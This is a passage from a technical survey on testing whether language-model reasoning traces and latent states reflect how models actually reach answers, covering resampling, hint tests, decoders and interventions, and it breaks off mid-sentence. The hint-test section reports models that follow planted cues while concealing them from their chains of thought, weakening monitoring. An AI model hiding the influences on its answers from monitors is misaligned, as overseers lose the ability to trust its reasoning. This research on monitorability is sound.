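Resampling avoids unusual text because the model writes every continuation itself. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) compared resampling with forced early answers on ten competition problems that a 14-billion-parameter model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Calculations appeared most important when the model was forced to answer early, but sentences in which it made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had the largest effects when 100 continuations were resampled per sentence. A plan such as "first find the total number of pages" may not change an immediate answer, but it can determine which calculations follow.

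Bogdan and colleagues measure how far a sentence changes the whole distribution of answers. Du and colleagues prefer a measure with a direction, which they take from reinforcement learning:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here $s$ is the prompt and the trace so far, and $a$ is the next step. $V(s)$ is the probability that the model reaches its original final answer if it continues from $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is that probability once the trace includes $a$. The step's *advantage* is $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, which is positive if the step makes the original answer more likely and negative if the step makes it less likely. Du and colleagues also calculate the advantage for reaching the correct answer, which can differ when the original answer is wrong.

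In their geometry example, the sentence that uncovered the sign error raised this probability from 0.52 to 0.94, an advantage of 0.42. With 50 continuations from each point, these figures correspond to 26 and 47 that reached the original answer. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.52 \times 0.48}{50} + \frac{0.94 \times 0.06}{50}} \approx 0.078$$

which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.27 to 0.57. The jump is too large to be noise, even after allowing for several hundred comparisons in the same trace.

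Smaller effects are much harder to establish. Du and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, comparing two points with 50 continuations each can reliably detect only jumps of about 0.28 or more. Detecting a jump of 0.1 would take about 392 continuations per point. The example trace has at least 305 steps, so even 50 continuations per step would add up to more than 15,000.

To detect smaller jumps with this many continuations, they divide each trace into stretches where the probability stays roughly constant and compare the stretches. A stretch of 25 steps with 50 continuations each provides 1,250 observations. They call a step *consequential* if there is at least a 95% probability that its advantage exceeds 0.1 in either direction, and if they can attribute the jump to that one step. When they repeated the analysis on a separate half of the continuations, 97% to 99% of these steps passed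 again, compared with 10% to 36% of the steps selected by a simple pairwise test. The method can still mislead when the probability climbs gradually. In simulations of a steady climb over five steps, it attributed the climb to a single step 81% of the time.

A step can be necessary even if its advantage, perfectly measured, is zero. Du and colleagues give the example of a model evaluating a logical expression. The model needs the value of one part to get the whole right, but it can work out that value every time. The probability of the final answer is therefore already 1 before the step, so the step can't raise it.

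The same thing can happen with John's books. Suppose the model writes "3\*400=1200" in 98% of continuations and then always answers 60, while in the other 2% it writes something else and never does. Then $V = 0.98$ and $Q = 1$, so the advantage is only 0.02, even though the answer depends entirely on the step. Du and colleagues derive a formula for comparing a step with its alternatives alone:

$$A_{\mathrm{LOO}}(s,a) = \frac{A(s,a)}{1 - \pi(a \mid s)}$$

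where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the model writes $a$ next, and LOO stands for "leave one out". In this case, the result is 0.02/0.02 = 1. As the step becomes certain, the advantage falls to zero and the formula becomes 0/0, because no alternatives are left to compare. Du and colleagues did not use this version in their experiments, since it requires a rule for deciding when two differently worded steps count as the same.

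Advantage is therefore best understood as showing where the outcome was still undecided. Inserting an error can reveal that a step matters even though its advantage is close to zero, for example if changing 1200 to 1400 leads the model to answer 70. Resampling is most informative on problems that a model solves only some of the time. Du and colleagues found fewer responses with consequential steps on GSM8K than on harder competition problems.

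### Whether a reader can see which steps matter

Du and colleagues asked language models to identify the consequential steps in mathematics responses by Qwen3-1.7B, a small model run without its long reasoning mode. Only 1.8% of the steps in their main test set were consequential, so they scored each judge by the area under its precision–recall curve, which is higher when the judge ranks those few steps above the rest. A random ranking scores about 0.02. Because the labels come from a limited number of continuations, even a perfect judge would score below 1. They estimated the best achievable score, or *noise ceiling*, at about 0.6 by using half the continuations to predict labels from the other half.

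The best judge without special training, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 0.065, about one-ninth of the ceiling. Critics, which are language models trained to predict the results of resampling from the text, scored 0.28 to 0.30 on responses with incorrect answers, roughly half the ceiling, but only 0.065 to 0.10 on correct responses.

The difference is especially clear in the critics' most confident choices. In incorrect responses, 55% to 60% of the top-ranked 0.5% of steps were consequential, close to the maximum possible 61% to 62%. In correct responses, only 8% to 16% of the top-ranked steps were consequential, although the maximum was 72%. The critics may have succeeded on incorrect responses partly because the consequential step often stated the final answer, which made it easy to identify.

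The untrained judges had at most 32 billion parameters, and their scores roughly tripled from the smallest to the best, so a frontier model might do considerably better. But the trained critics gained little from size, which suggests that the text limits what a reader can recover. This limit follows partly from the definition of advantage. A reader can often see that a calculation needs an earlier result without knowing whether the model would have produced that result anyway, and so can understand the argument but still fail to predict advantage.

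### When deletion changes the wording

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested people on a different measure, how deleting one sentence affects a later one. They took traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on 15 GSM8K problems. For each target sentence, they deleted one earlier sentence, kept the others and had the model write the target again. They used *greedy decoding*, which always picks the most probable next token, to keep random variation from affecting the result. A language model then rated how similar the old and new targets were. A rating of 2 or lower out of 10 counted as a change, and 8 or higher as no change.

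Eighty people answered 50 questions each. For each question, they had to pick which of four earlier sentences had changed the target when it was deleted. They also saw how the new version began. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Accuracy was much higher on R1's traces (37.8%) than on Qwen3's (20.9%). Participants did worse than guessing on Qwen3, so their expectations were wrong in a consistent direction.

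For the 25 questions on which at least half the participants agreed, the share of majority choices that were correct is given as 42% in the paper's abstract and 40% in the main text. Only 40% fits, because it is exactly 10 correct answers, while 42% would be ten and a half. But the 40% figure is imprecise, because someone guessing on 25 four-option questions would get at least 10 right about 7% of the time.

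A more serious objection is that greedy decoding can turn a small difference in probability into a different sentence. Suppose a model has a 51% chance of continuing with a calculation and a 49% chance of continuing with a plan. If deleting "Hmm" reverses those figures, the greedy output always switches from the calculation to the plan, although each probability has changed by only two percentage points.

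Levy and colleagues print eight of their questions in full, and several support this objection:

- In a problem about a dance class, the original target is "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4", and the new one starts to calculate 25% of 16. These are the same calculation, but the test counts them as different.
- In a problem about vacuum cleaners, they delete the sentence that restates how many were sold at each house. The model responds by restating the sales, so the target changes because the model repairs the trace.
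- In a problem about a download, they delete a sentence in which the model proposes to break the problem into parts, and the new target begins with the same proposal.
- In a problem about drinking glasses, deleting the opening "Okay, let's see" makes the model state its conclusion where it had previously stopped to check it. That is a real effect, but the deleted sentence contributes nothing to the arithmetic.

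Other examples look more like logical dependence. When Levy and colleagues deleted the sentence establishing that 16 students remain, the model reconsidered who remained instead of going straight on to calculate 25% of 16. They checked 200 of the similarity judgements by hand and found them all accurate, which confirms that the sentences differed but not that the reasoning did.

The objection therefore holds for some of the questions, though eight examples are too few to show how many. The study is good evidence that people cannot predict which deletion will change a model's next sentence, but weak evidence that they misunderstand how the model solves the problem, especially since it does not report whether any deletion changed the final answer.

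A stronger version would sample many continuations and look for the target's meaning anywhere in the later text. Bogdan and colleagues define the influence of sentence $S_i$ on a later sentence $S_j$ in this way:

$$I(i \to j) = P(S_j \text{ appears} \mid S_i) - P(S_j \text{ appears} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)$$

where $T_i$ is a resampled sentence with a different meaning. A sentence that merely moves to a later position still counts as present, and a shift of two percentage points scores 0.02. This isn't a settled standard either. When Bogdan and colleagues blocked the model's attention to each sentence and measured the effect on later ones, the results had an average rank correlation of only 0.20 with those from resampling. A simpler control for the original study would be to replace the deleted sentence with a paraphrase and count how often the target changes. Only changes beyond that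 rate would be evidence that the sentence's meaning mattered.

### Planting a hint in the prompt

Turpin and colleagues introduced hint tests in 2023, and Chen, Benton and others applied them to reasoning models in 2025. The researcher adds a cue that favours a particular answer, such as the professor's 60 in John's problem, and checks whether the trace mentions the cue when the model adopts that answer. The prompts also work with latent models, but a decoder then has to supply the text to check.

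In the version that Zaman and Srivastava use, the model first answers the question without a hint. The researcher then picks a different option at random, $L_h$, and adds a hint in its favour. If $c_h$ is the new chain and $\hat{y}_h$ is the new answer, the omission rate is

$$\frac{\#\{\hat{y}_h = L_h \text{ and } c_h \text{ omits the hint}\}}{\#\{\hat{y}_h = L_h\}}$$

The rate includes only questions on which the model switched to the hinted answer. Across three models with three to eight billion parameters, it was at least 80% for every dataset and kind of hint. It was close to 100% when the hint was a tag in the question's metadata or a pattern of black squares marking the answer. These figures depend on a language model's judgments of whether each chain mentioned the hint, which matched the researchers' labels 80% of the time.

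Some switches have nothing to do with the hint, because models don't always give the same answer twice. Suppose a model switches to the hinted option on 10 questions out of 100 and mentions the hint in 2 of them, for an omission rate of 80%. If 4 of the other 8 switches would have happened without the hint, there was no influence to report in those cases, and the real rate is 4 out of 6, or 67%.

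*CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions, where a model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance. It also uses only wrong hints and questions that the model answers correctly without a hint, so a switch to the hinted answer is unlikely to be an ordinary mistake. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) instead subtracts the rate at which the model picks the hinted option without a hint.

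Dhoot and colleagues tested 11 recent models on graduate-level science questions and reported separately how often each model followed a hint and how often it then concealed having done so. Models that followed hints more often did not necessarily conceal it more often. Gemini 3 Flash followed simple hints most often but had an average concealment rate, while GPT-5.5 had the highest concealment rate but followed hints only moderately often. The number of hidden influences depends on both rates, although Dhoot and colleagues argue that the risk for monitoring comes from concealment. For example, a model that follows 40 hints and conceals 25% of them hides 10 influences, while a model that follows 10 hints and conceals 80% of them hides 8.

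Concealed following also depended on the hint's difficulty, dropping close to the no-hint level for most of the 11 models when following the hint required a calculation. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed such hints often, but almost always disclosed it. High omission rates for simple hints therefore don't carry over to influences that a model has to work through in writing. Dhoot and colleagues acknowledge they can't tell whether models declined to follow the difficult hints or were unable to decode them. The hint's placement may also matter. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) points out that most studies put the cue in the user's message, and compares this with putting the same text in a tool's output.

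A trace that omits the hint leaves out one cause of the answer, but mentioning the hint doesn't show that the rest of the trace is accurate. A model still passes the test if it credits the professor but falsely adds that it checked the division. It can also pass by mentioning the hint in a closing remark, after the hint has determined the answer. Jia and colleagues observe that researchers have to design such a test for each shortcut they suspect, so it can't reveal a cause that nobody thought to plant.

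Zaman and Srivastava argue that a chain omitting a hint may only be incomplete. To support this, they sample several chains for each question and calculate the probability that at least one mentions the hint. For Gemma-3-4B with the professor's hint, this probability approached 90% with 16 chains. But a low rate of mention is enough to produce that result: if each chain independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would do so about 89% of the time. The result shows that the model sometimes reports the hint, but a monitor usually sees only one chain. Extra chains made little difference for the metadata and black-square hints.

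Macar and colleagues studied how a hint influences written reasoning that never mentions it. They took 40 such chains of thought in which the model had adopted a wrong hinted answer, copied the opening sentences of each into a prompt without the hint, and let the model continue 100 times. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model reached the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. With a hint, the model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often, so it reconsidered less. They describe this as a real but biased reasoning process that may contain no single false statement for a monitor to find.

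Du and colleagues found what looks like the opposite when they measured advantage in a hint test. They gave Qwen3-1.7B, this time with its long reasoning mode on, 100 online posts about personal conflicts whose writers most readers had judged to be in the wrong. Adding a cue, a sentence claiming that an expert disagreed with that judgement, raised the share of answers in the writer's favour from 37% to 95%. The share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% without the cue to 15% with it. In one example, the probability of the final answer was close to 1 from the start, so even sentences about the expert's opinion could add nothing to it. That trace could pass a hint test even though none of its steps changed the likely answer.

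Du and colleagues left the hint in the prompt, so it influenced every resampled continuation, and a biased sentence could add little further bias. Macar and colleagues removed the hint, so any remaining bias had to come from the copied text. A low advantage with the hint present therefore doesn't show that the text has no influence of its own. A researcher can separate the hint's direct influence from the text's by running the same chain with and without the hint in the prompt and comparing how often the model reaches the hinted answer.

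## Decoding continuous states and checking the decoder

Researchers can read and edit written reasoning directly when they test it, but they have to decode a continuous state first, so they also need to test the decoder's accuracy.

*Decoder accuracy* is the share of a decoder's outputs that match the right answer. Nobody can look up what a vector contains, so researchers compare the outputs with a substitute for the right answer. The choice of substitute depends on the kind of decoder.

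| Decoder | Output | What counts as right | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | A ranked list of tokens | The steps of a reference solution | Share of problems whose steps all appear in the lists |
| Probe | A label | A label known from the problem | Accuracy or AUROC on new problems |
| Verbaliser | Sentences | A reference text, the original vector or facts about the input | Share of correct answers or claims, or how well the text allows a second model to rebuild the vector |

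### Three kinds of decoder

The *logit lens* applies the model's own output step to a hidden state. For the hidden state $h^{(\ell)}$ after layer $\ell$, it computes

$$p^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{softmax}(W h^{(\ell)})$$

and lists the most probable tokens. A Coconut state comes from the last layer, where the model would normally use $W$ to choose a word, so the lens treats the state as if it were about to become text. Vectors from earlier layers may not suit $W$. The *tuned lens* adds a learned correction for each layer, $h^{(\ell)} + T_\ell(h^{(\ell)})$, before multiplying by $W$. Its training brings the decoded probabilities close to the model's final output.

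A lens score depends on how many entries are searched for a match. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) uses a tuned lens and counts a concept as present if its token is in the top 100 at any layer, at either of two positions. In a 32-layer model, that is up to 6,400 entries, so a match is much weaker evidence than one in a single top-ten list. The lens also shows only single tokens. Llama splits numbers above 999 into several tokens, so the 1200 in the problem about John's books would never appear as one entry.

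A *probe* is a small classifier trained on states with known labels. The simplest is linear:

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(A h + b)$$

To test whether a state contains the first intermediate result, a researcher could collect states from thousands of problems, label each with that result, fit $A$ and $b$, and measure accuracy on new problems. A probe can find information that doesn't correspond to any token, but only information that the researcher has labeled. The labels also assume that the model followed the reference solution. If the model instead calculated 1,000 pages for John, a probe that correctly reads 1,000 from the state is scored as wrong.

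A *verbaliser* is a language model that takes a vector as input and writes text about it. The decoder in SIM-CoT is an example, and the right answer for each state is the written step that training paired with it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, score the text without a reference. In their natural language autoencoder (NLA), a verbaliser describes a hidden state $h$ in a text $z$, and a second model, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild $h$ from $z$ alone. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

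$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h}(z) \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\hat{h}(z)$ is the reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ is the average hidden state. Perfect reconstruction gives 1, and always guessing the average gives 0. Their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8. They scale vectors to the same length before comparing them, so only direction matters. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) writes the training reward as $-2(1-\cos(h,\hat{h}))$, which is 0 for a perfect match, −2 for a vector at right angles and −4 for one in the opposite direction. These NLAs describe hidden states of models that reason in text, but the same score would work for continuous states.

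### Checking that the model needs its states

Dilgren and Wiegreffe decoded states from Coconut and CODI, each built on GPT-2 and on a one-billion-parameter Llama. Before decoding, they stopped the reasoning after zero to five continuous states and compared each answer with the one after all six. The *first match* is the smallest number of states that produces the full-length answer. The *stable match* is the smallest number after which the answer no longer changes. If a model answers 50, 40, 60, 50, 60, 60 and 60 after zero to six states, the first match is two and the stable match is four.

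On the two logic datasets, both numbers were close to zero. An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the states contribute nothing, since they might still make the model more confident. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore also replaced each state with the average state for its position, which removes any information about the particular question. Accuracy on the logic datasets changed by at most 0.2 points. On arithmetic, the models did need their states, but to very different degrees:

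| Model | States used before the answer is stable | Accuracy lost with average states |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut on GPT-2 | 69.0% | 26.0 points |
| CODI on GPT-2 | 53.6% | 31.5 points |
| CODI on Llama | 37.7% | 25.0 points |
| Coconut on Llama | 22.5% | 5.8 points |

Coconut on Llama barely relies on its states even here, so decoding them reveals less about how it reaches its answers. How much a model relies on its states also depends on training. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained Coconut models to answer in every mode, the latent mode was no better than answering directly on arithmetic either (22.1% against 22.4% on GPT-2). Researchers should therefore repeat this check on the exact model and dataset they plan to decode.

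### Searching for a known solution

Dilgren and Wiegreffe then restricted their analysis to arithmetic and searched for reference solutions in the top ten tokens at each position. The search works backwards from the answer and requires each step's operands to appear earlier than its result. It ignores arithmetic signs, which the lens rarely showed. Each problem had one to ten accepted solutions.

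In the crossword and sudoku problem, Carmen solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. With Coconut on GPT-2, the numbers 30, 40 and 70 were at the top of the lists in the right order. The position before 30 listed the operands 3 and 10 just below a separator, and the position before 40 listed 5 and 8 in the same way. The search therefore found every step in order. But 70 was at the seventh position, and Coconut feeds back only the first six of these vectors, so only 30 and 40 appeared in continuous states.

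With this model, the search found the original reference solution for 54% of all correctly answered problems. Accepting alternative solutions raised the figure to 65%. It reached 93% when numbers from the question counted as operands even if the lens didn't show them. The other three models scored between 65% and 71% under that last rule, but only 8% to 17% without it.

The overall range of 65% to 93% therefore mostly shows that intermediate results appear in the right order. For Carmen's problem, the search would have to find only 30 and 40 before the final 70, because the question supplies the other four numbers. Longer solutions were harder to find; for Coconut on GPT-2, the rate fell from 99% for two steps to 38% for five.

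*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* uses a stricter rule, accepting only the top token at each position, and finds the intermediate results in order for 39% of questions with CODI and 19% with Coconut. These shares are lower than Dilgren and Wiegreffe's but not directly comparable, because theirs cover only correct answers. A decoding rate still needs to be reported with its matching rule, since a stricter rule gives a lower rate.

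The search misses some solutions that are present. In one problem, the reference solution adds 36 and 40 to get 76, then adds 46. The model apparently added all three at once, so 76 never appeared. In another, the model represented 30% as 30, but the search was for 30/100. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore describe their rates as a lower bound.

But the search can also produce false matches. It counts the first non-zero token of a long number as the whole number, so a 5 can count as 0.5. A top-ten list can also include numbers that the model doesn't use. When the models answered incorrectly, the correct answer was among the top ten at the answer position in 46.5% to 56.0% of cases. The search found a complete correct solution for 24% to 36% of the wrong answers.

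### Extracting steps without a reference

Dilgren and Wiegreffe's last method does not use a reference solution, because one is little help in finding out how a model made a mistake. It takes the highest-ranked integer at each position as the result of a step, lists the calculations that could have produced it, and tests them by changing the question.

In Carmen's problem, 30 could come from 10×3 or from 5×8−10. A researcher can test which by changing the number of crosswords from 3 to 4. The lens should then show 40 if the state contains the result of 10×3, but still show 30 if it contains the result of 5×8−10. The method makes three such changes for each candidate step, then links the verified steps into a solution that ends in the model's answer.

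The test used 460 problems in which every number was unique and fitted into one token. For Coconut on GPT-2, the method found and verified a solution for 93% of correct answers if one of the three changes had to give the expected result for each step, 84% if two had to, and 67% if all three had to.

The loosest rule can accept a wrong calculation. In one of Dilgren and Wiegreffe's examples, Ali has 22 medals, his friend has 5 fewer, and the lens shows 17. The calculation 22−5 passes all three tests, but 5+22−10 also passes one, because changing 22 to 23 raises both results to 18. The strictest rule can reject a real step if the model makes an arithmetic mistake on the changed question. 67% is the safer figure for a claim about which calculation a state represents.

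The method succeeded much less often on wrong answers than on correct ones, with a gap of up to 62 percentage points for Coconut on GPT-2. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the model skips steps when it goes wrong. But extraction would also fail if the model used a calculation outside the list of candidates, so a failure doesn't establish that a step is missing. The success rate for Coconut was also up to 49 points lower on Llama than on GPT-2. Coconut on Llama hardly needed its states, so the rate may be lower because the states went unused rather than because they were harder to read.

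### Controls for a decoder

A high score has several possible explanations besides the one a researcher hopes for. Each of these controls excludes one:

| Control | Procedure | Explanation it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Random targets | Search for solutions to other problems | The decoder's output is so broad that it matches anything |
| Close rivals | Search for wrong solutions built from the same numbers | The decoder recovers the topic or the numbers but not the steps |
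| Input-only baseline | Give the decoder the question without the state | The decoder works out the answer from the question |
| Control task | Train the same decoder on random labels | The decoder can learn any labels, whatever they mean |
| Held-out questions | Test on questions absent from training | The decoder memorised particular questions |
| Limited power | Repeat with a simpler decoder | The decoder performs the calculation itself |

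For each problem, Dilgren and Wiegreffe tried five random targets, which were solutions to other problems with the same number of steps. They found at least one of the five in only 2% to 8% of cases. This rules out the possibility that almost any solution could be found in a top-ten list. But when numbers from the question count as operands, most of the correct solution's operands count as found without being decoded, which is rarely true of a solution to another problem. A closer comparison for Carmen's problem would be 10×8=80, 5×3=15 and 80+15=95, which uses the same numbers in the wrong combinations.

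*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* also uses a control model trained to answer without reasoning. In that model, the lens found the intermediate results in order for 3.8% of questions, and random values matched at most 0.3% of the time. The 3.8% figure is the more demanding baseline because it includes numbers that might appear in any model trained on such questions.

Similarity scores, such as those between latent vectors and written steps in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, also need a baseline from random targets. Vectors from the same question may resemble each other regardless of which steps they represent. The evidence that a latent vector represents a particular step is how much more similar it is to that step than to other steps of the same solution.

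How well a verbaliser's text scores depends heavily on how similar the competing text is. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) used an NLA's reconstructor to test which of two texts better matched a hidden state. The verbaliser's text matched better than texts about other conversations in all 320 comparisons, but it matched better than a fluent rewrite with one claim replaced by a false one only 60.2% of the time. The standard error is 6.7 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 47% to 73% and includes the 50% expected from guessing. The test covers one NLA and assumes that the verbaliser's original text is true. If the replaced claim was already false, the original was no more accurate than the rewrite.

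The text can also be false even when reconstruction is good. The blog post *how robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an NLA whose first training stage used deliberately false statements about the input. It reached an FVE of 0.68, although 99.3% of its claims didn't fit the input. A normally trained NLA reached 0.70, and 92.4% of its claims didn't fit. The false statements usually quoted the last word of the input correctly, and an NLA whose first stage used only the paragraph about that word reached 0.67, so a correct quotation could account for most of the score.

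By contrast, the post reports that the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE (0.61), but the text supported 64% of its claims about themes and 24% of its claims about details. Although the two evaluations used different judges, a gap this large makes FVE a poor guide to accuracy.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to the score. Squared error rewards a text for allowing one good guess at the vector, so two texts that describe different ranges of possible vectors get the same score if they lead to the same best guess. The paper instead proposes rewarding the verbaliser according to how probable the real vector is, given the text. In tests on three model families, this slowed the growth of false claims during training and kept the gains in usefulness.

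### Decoders that can work from the question

Any decoder that is itself a language model needs an input-only baseline. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two verbalisers on factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. LIT fine-tunes a language model to answer questions about hidden states, while Patchscopes inserts a hidden state into a model without further training. The baseline was the same language model, given the original text but no hidden state.

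| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Neither verbaliser beat the baseline on average, so these scores give no evidence that either one extracted information from the hidden state beyond what the input contained. Patchscopes did worst even though the scoring favoured it, because its answer counted as correct if it appeared in any of the outputs from inserting the state at different layers. Li and colleagues then tested models with different factual knowledge. When the verbaliser contained knowledge that the model under study lacked, it often used that knowledge to answer.

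Reconstruction scores need the same baseline. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an NLA that reads hidden states from 12 consecutive positions and reaches an FVE of about 0.8. Its texts copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the input. A reconstructor that saw only the last 12 tokens of the input, with no description, reached 0.64, so only about 0.16 of the NLA's score is clearly more than copying could achieve. According to the paper, this isn't a major problem at present, because the NLA did about as well as the standard version on most other evaluations.

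With latent models, a capable verbaliser can solve school arithmetic from the question alone, which can make the baseline almost too strong. As in prediction tests, the informative cases are those the latent model gets wrong. The logit lens is less prone to this problem because it multiplies by a fixed matrix and has no training of its own.

### Limiting what a probe can learn

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed a test of how much a probe can learn regardless of meaning. Their real task was to label each word in a sentence as a noun, verb or other part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can succeed at this only by memorising which word has which label. They call the difference in accuracy *selectivity*:

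$$\text{selectivity} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{real}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{control}}$$

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe gained only 0.1 points over the linear one on the real task, but 21.6 points on the random one. Reducing its hidden layer to ten units barely lowered its accuracy on the real task and made it far more selective. Dropout, a popular way to keep probes simple, did not reliably help. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. In Hewitt and Liang's language model, probes on the first layer had higher accuracy than probes on the second (97.2 against 96.6), but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

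Later papers dispute what the control task measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the task isn't much like language, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but always has the same label in the control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the vectors came from a model with random weights. Control accuracy therefore depends on the vectors as well as the probe. Selectivity is still useful for choosing between probes on the same states, but it isn't a pure measure of a probe's power.

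For reasoning states, the control has to account for each state's position. Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite earlier work by Cywiński and others in which CODI stored the first two intermediate results of three-step problems in its third and fifth states. A probe that predicted whether a state contains a result could do well on such problems just by recognising the state's position.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to separate successful from failed states in written reasoning, with two controls to check whether the probes rely only on a state's position. The first control gives every state at a position the same random label, so a probe can succeed by learning positions alone. The second shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which keeps the success rate for each position but breaks the link with individual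 questions. All 50 probes outperformed the second control, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen, so they had learned something about individual states as well as positions.

Researchers should split the decoder's training and test data by question, keeping reworded or renumbered versions of a question in the same set. Continuous states from one question share much of their content, so splitting the states at random would put parts of the same question in both sets.

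### Patterns that look like a search

Even when a decoder passes all these controls, researchers can still disagree about what its output means. Hao and colleagues interpreted the model's reasoning on ProsQA as search because its states spread probability over several candidates. Dilgren and Wiegreffe point out that the published analysis doesn't identify the top candidate. In their own analysis, the top candidate was the model's final answer.

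In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) sorted the candidates by role before interpreting them. Suppose Rex is a dax, every dax is a wug and a zug, and every wug is a blicket. The question is whether Rex is a blicket or a gorple. The correct next step is "wug", the wrong neighbour is "zug", and the target is "blicket". If a model works step by step, "wug" should come before "blicket".

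Models that reasoned in text showed that order. In Coconut models fine-tuned from ordinary language models, the target dominated from the first step, and removing every continuous state lowered accuracy by at most one point. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues conclude that these models find the answer while reading the question and then copy it through their states. Their analysis rescales the candidates' probabilities to add up to 1, which hides how much probability the lens gave them in total.

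Small models trained from scratch behaved differently. Their states favoured the correct next step but left substantial probability on the wrong neighbours, which is consistent with a parallel search. Removing the continuous states cut a two-layer model's accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%. That drop may exaggerate the model's dependence on its states, because it was trained to output the first node after one state, the second after two, and so on. Its output with no states may therefore not have represented a final answer. Still, these models are a counterexample to the idea that each state holds one readable step, and a score based only on the top token would miss the alternatives.

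Even a real pattern may not come from latent reasoning. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* describes a control model that keeps Coconut's extra positions and training schedule but doesn't feed the states back. If the lens shows the same pattern in that model, feedback isn't needed to explain it. A second control tests whether the pattern depends on the training schedule by keeping the feedback but disrupting the order of the training stages.

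### How far the decoding results extend

Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge that the logit lens may work so well on Coconut and CODI because both learned from correct written solutions. A model that developed latent reasoning during its original training might use representations that don't correspond to words.

The extraction method also depends on arithmetic, because it needs steps with a single definite result, a small set of possible operations, and distinct numbers that each fit into one token. In a logic problem where every step gives "true" or "false", several steps would produce the same output, so the method couldn't distinguish them. Open-ended tasks such as planning or writing code meet even fewer of these conditions.

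The answer also doesn't have to depend on what a decoder finds. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* changed an intermediate value in the question and checked whether the lens and the answer reflected the change. With Coconut, the lens showed the new values for 45% of question pairs, but the answer changed to match for only 9%. With CODI, the lens showed the new values for 25%, while the answer changed to match for 40%. The lens therefore found numbers in Coconut that often didn't carry through to the answer, and missed information in CODI that the answer depended on.

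## Intervening on continuous states

To test whether a model uses a number that a decoder found in a continuous state, a researcher changes the state, lets the model continue, and checks whether and how the answer changes.

### The procedure and a worked swap

The researcher first runs the model normally and stores its continuous states $h_1, \ldots, h_K$ and its answer $y$. The next step is to replace one state, $h_t$, and let the model recompute every later state. The replacement can be a vector of zeros, the average state for that position, random noise, or the state from the same position in another problem. This last kind of replacement is called *patching*. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* measures the effect over $N$ problems with the flip rate:

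$$\mathrm{Flip}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\tilde{y}_i^{(t)} \neq y_i\right]$$

where $\tilde{y}_i^{(t)}$ is the answer after the change at step $t$. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* also measures the change in the log-probability of a target answer, which picks up effects too small to change the answer.

Neither measure shows whether the answer changed as the state's content predicts. In Carmen's problem, 3 crosswords take 30 minutes, 8 sudokus take 40, and the model answers 70. A second problem, the *donor*, has 4 crosswords and 2 sudokus, which take 40 + 10 = 50 minutes. The researcher replaces the state encoding 30 in Carmen's problem with the state encoding 40 in the donor. If the model adds the value encoded in that state to the 40 minutes for Carmen's sudokus, its answer should rise by 10, to 80.

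| Answer after the swap | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 80 | The model used the new 40 in its sum |
| 70 | The model didn't use the state, or made up for the change |
| 50 | The state carried over the donor's final answer |
| Anything else | The swap disrupted the calculation |

A donor with 4 crosswords and 8 sudokus would be a poor choice, because its own answer is 80 and the researcher couldn't tell copying from adding.

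The swap needs two controls. A state from another problem that also encodes 30 should leave the answer at 70; if it doesn't, swapping is harmful in itself. An unrelated vector of the same size should rarely produce 80. The effect of the content is then

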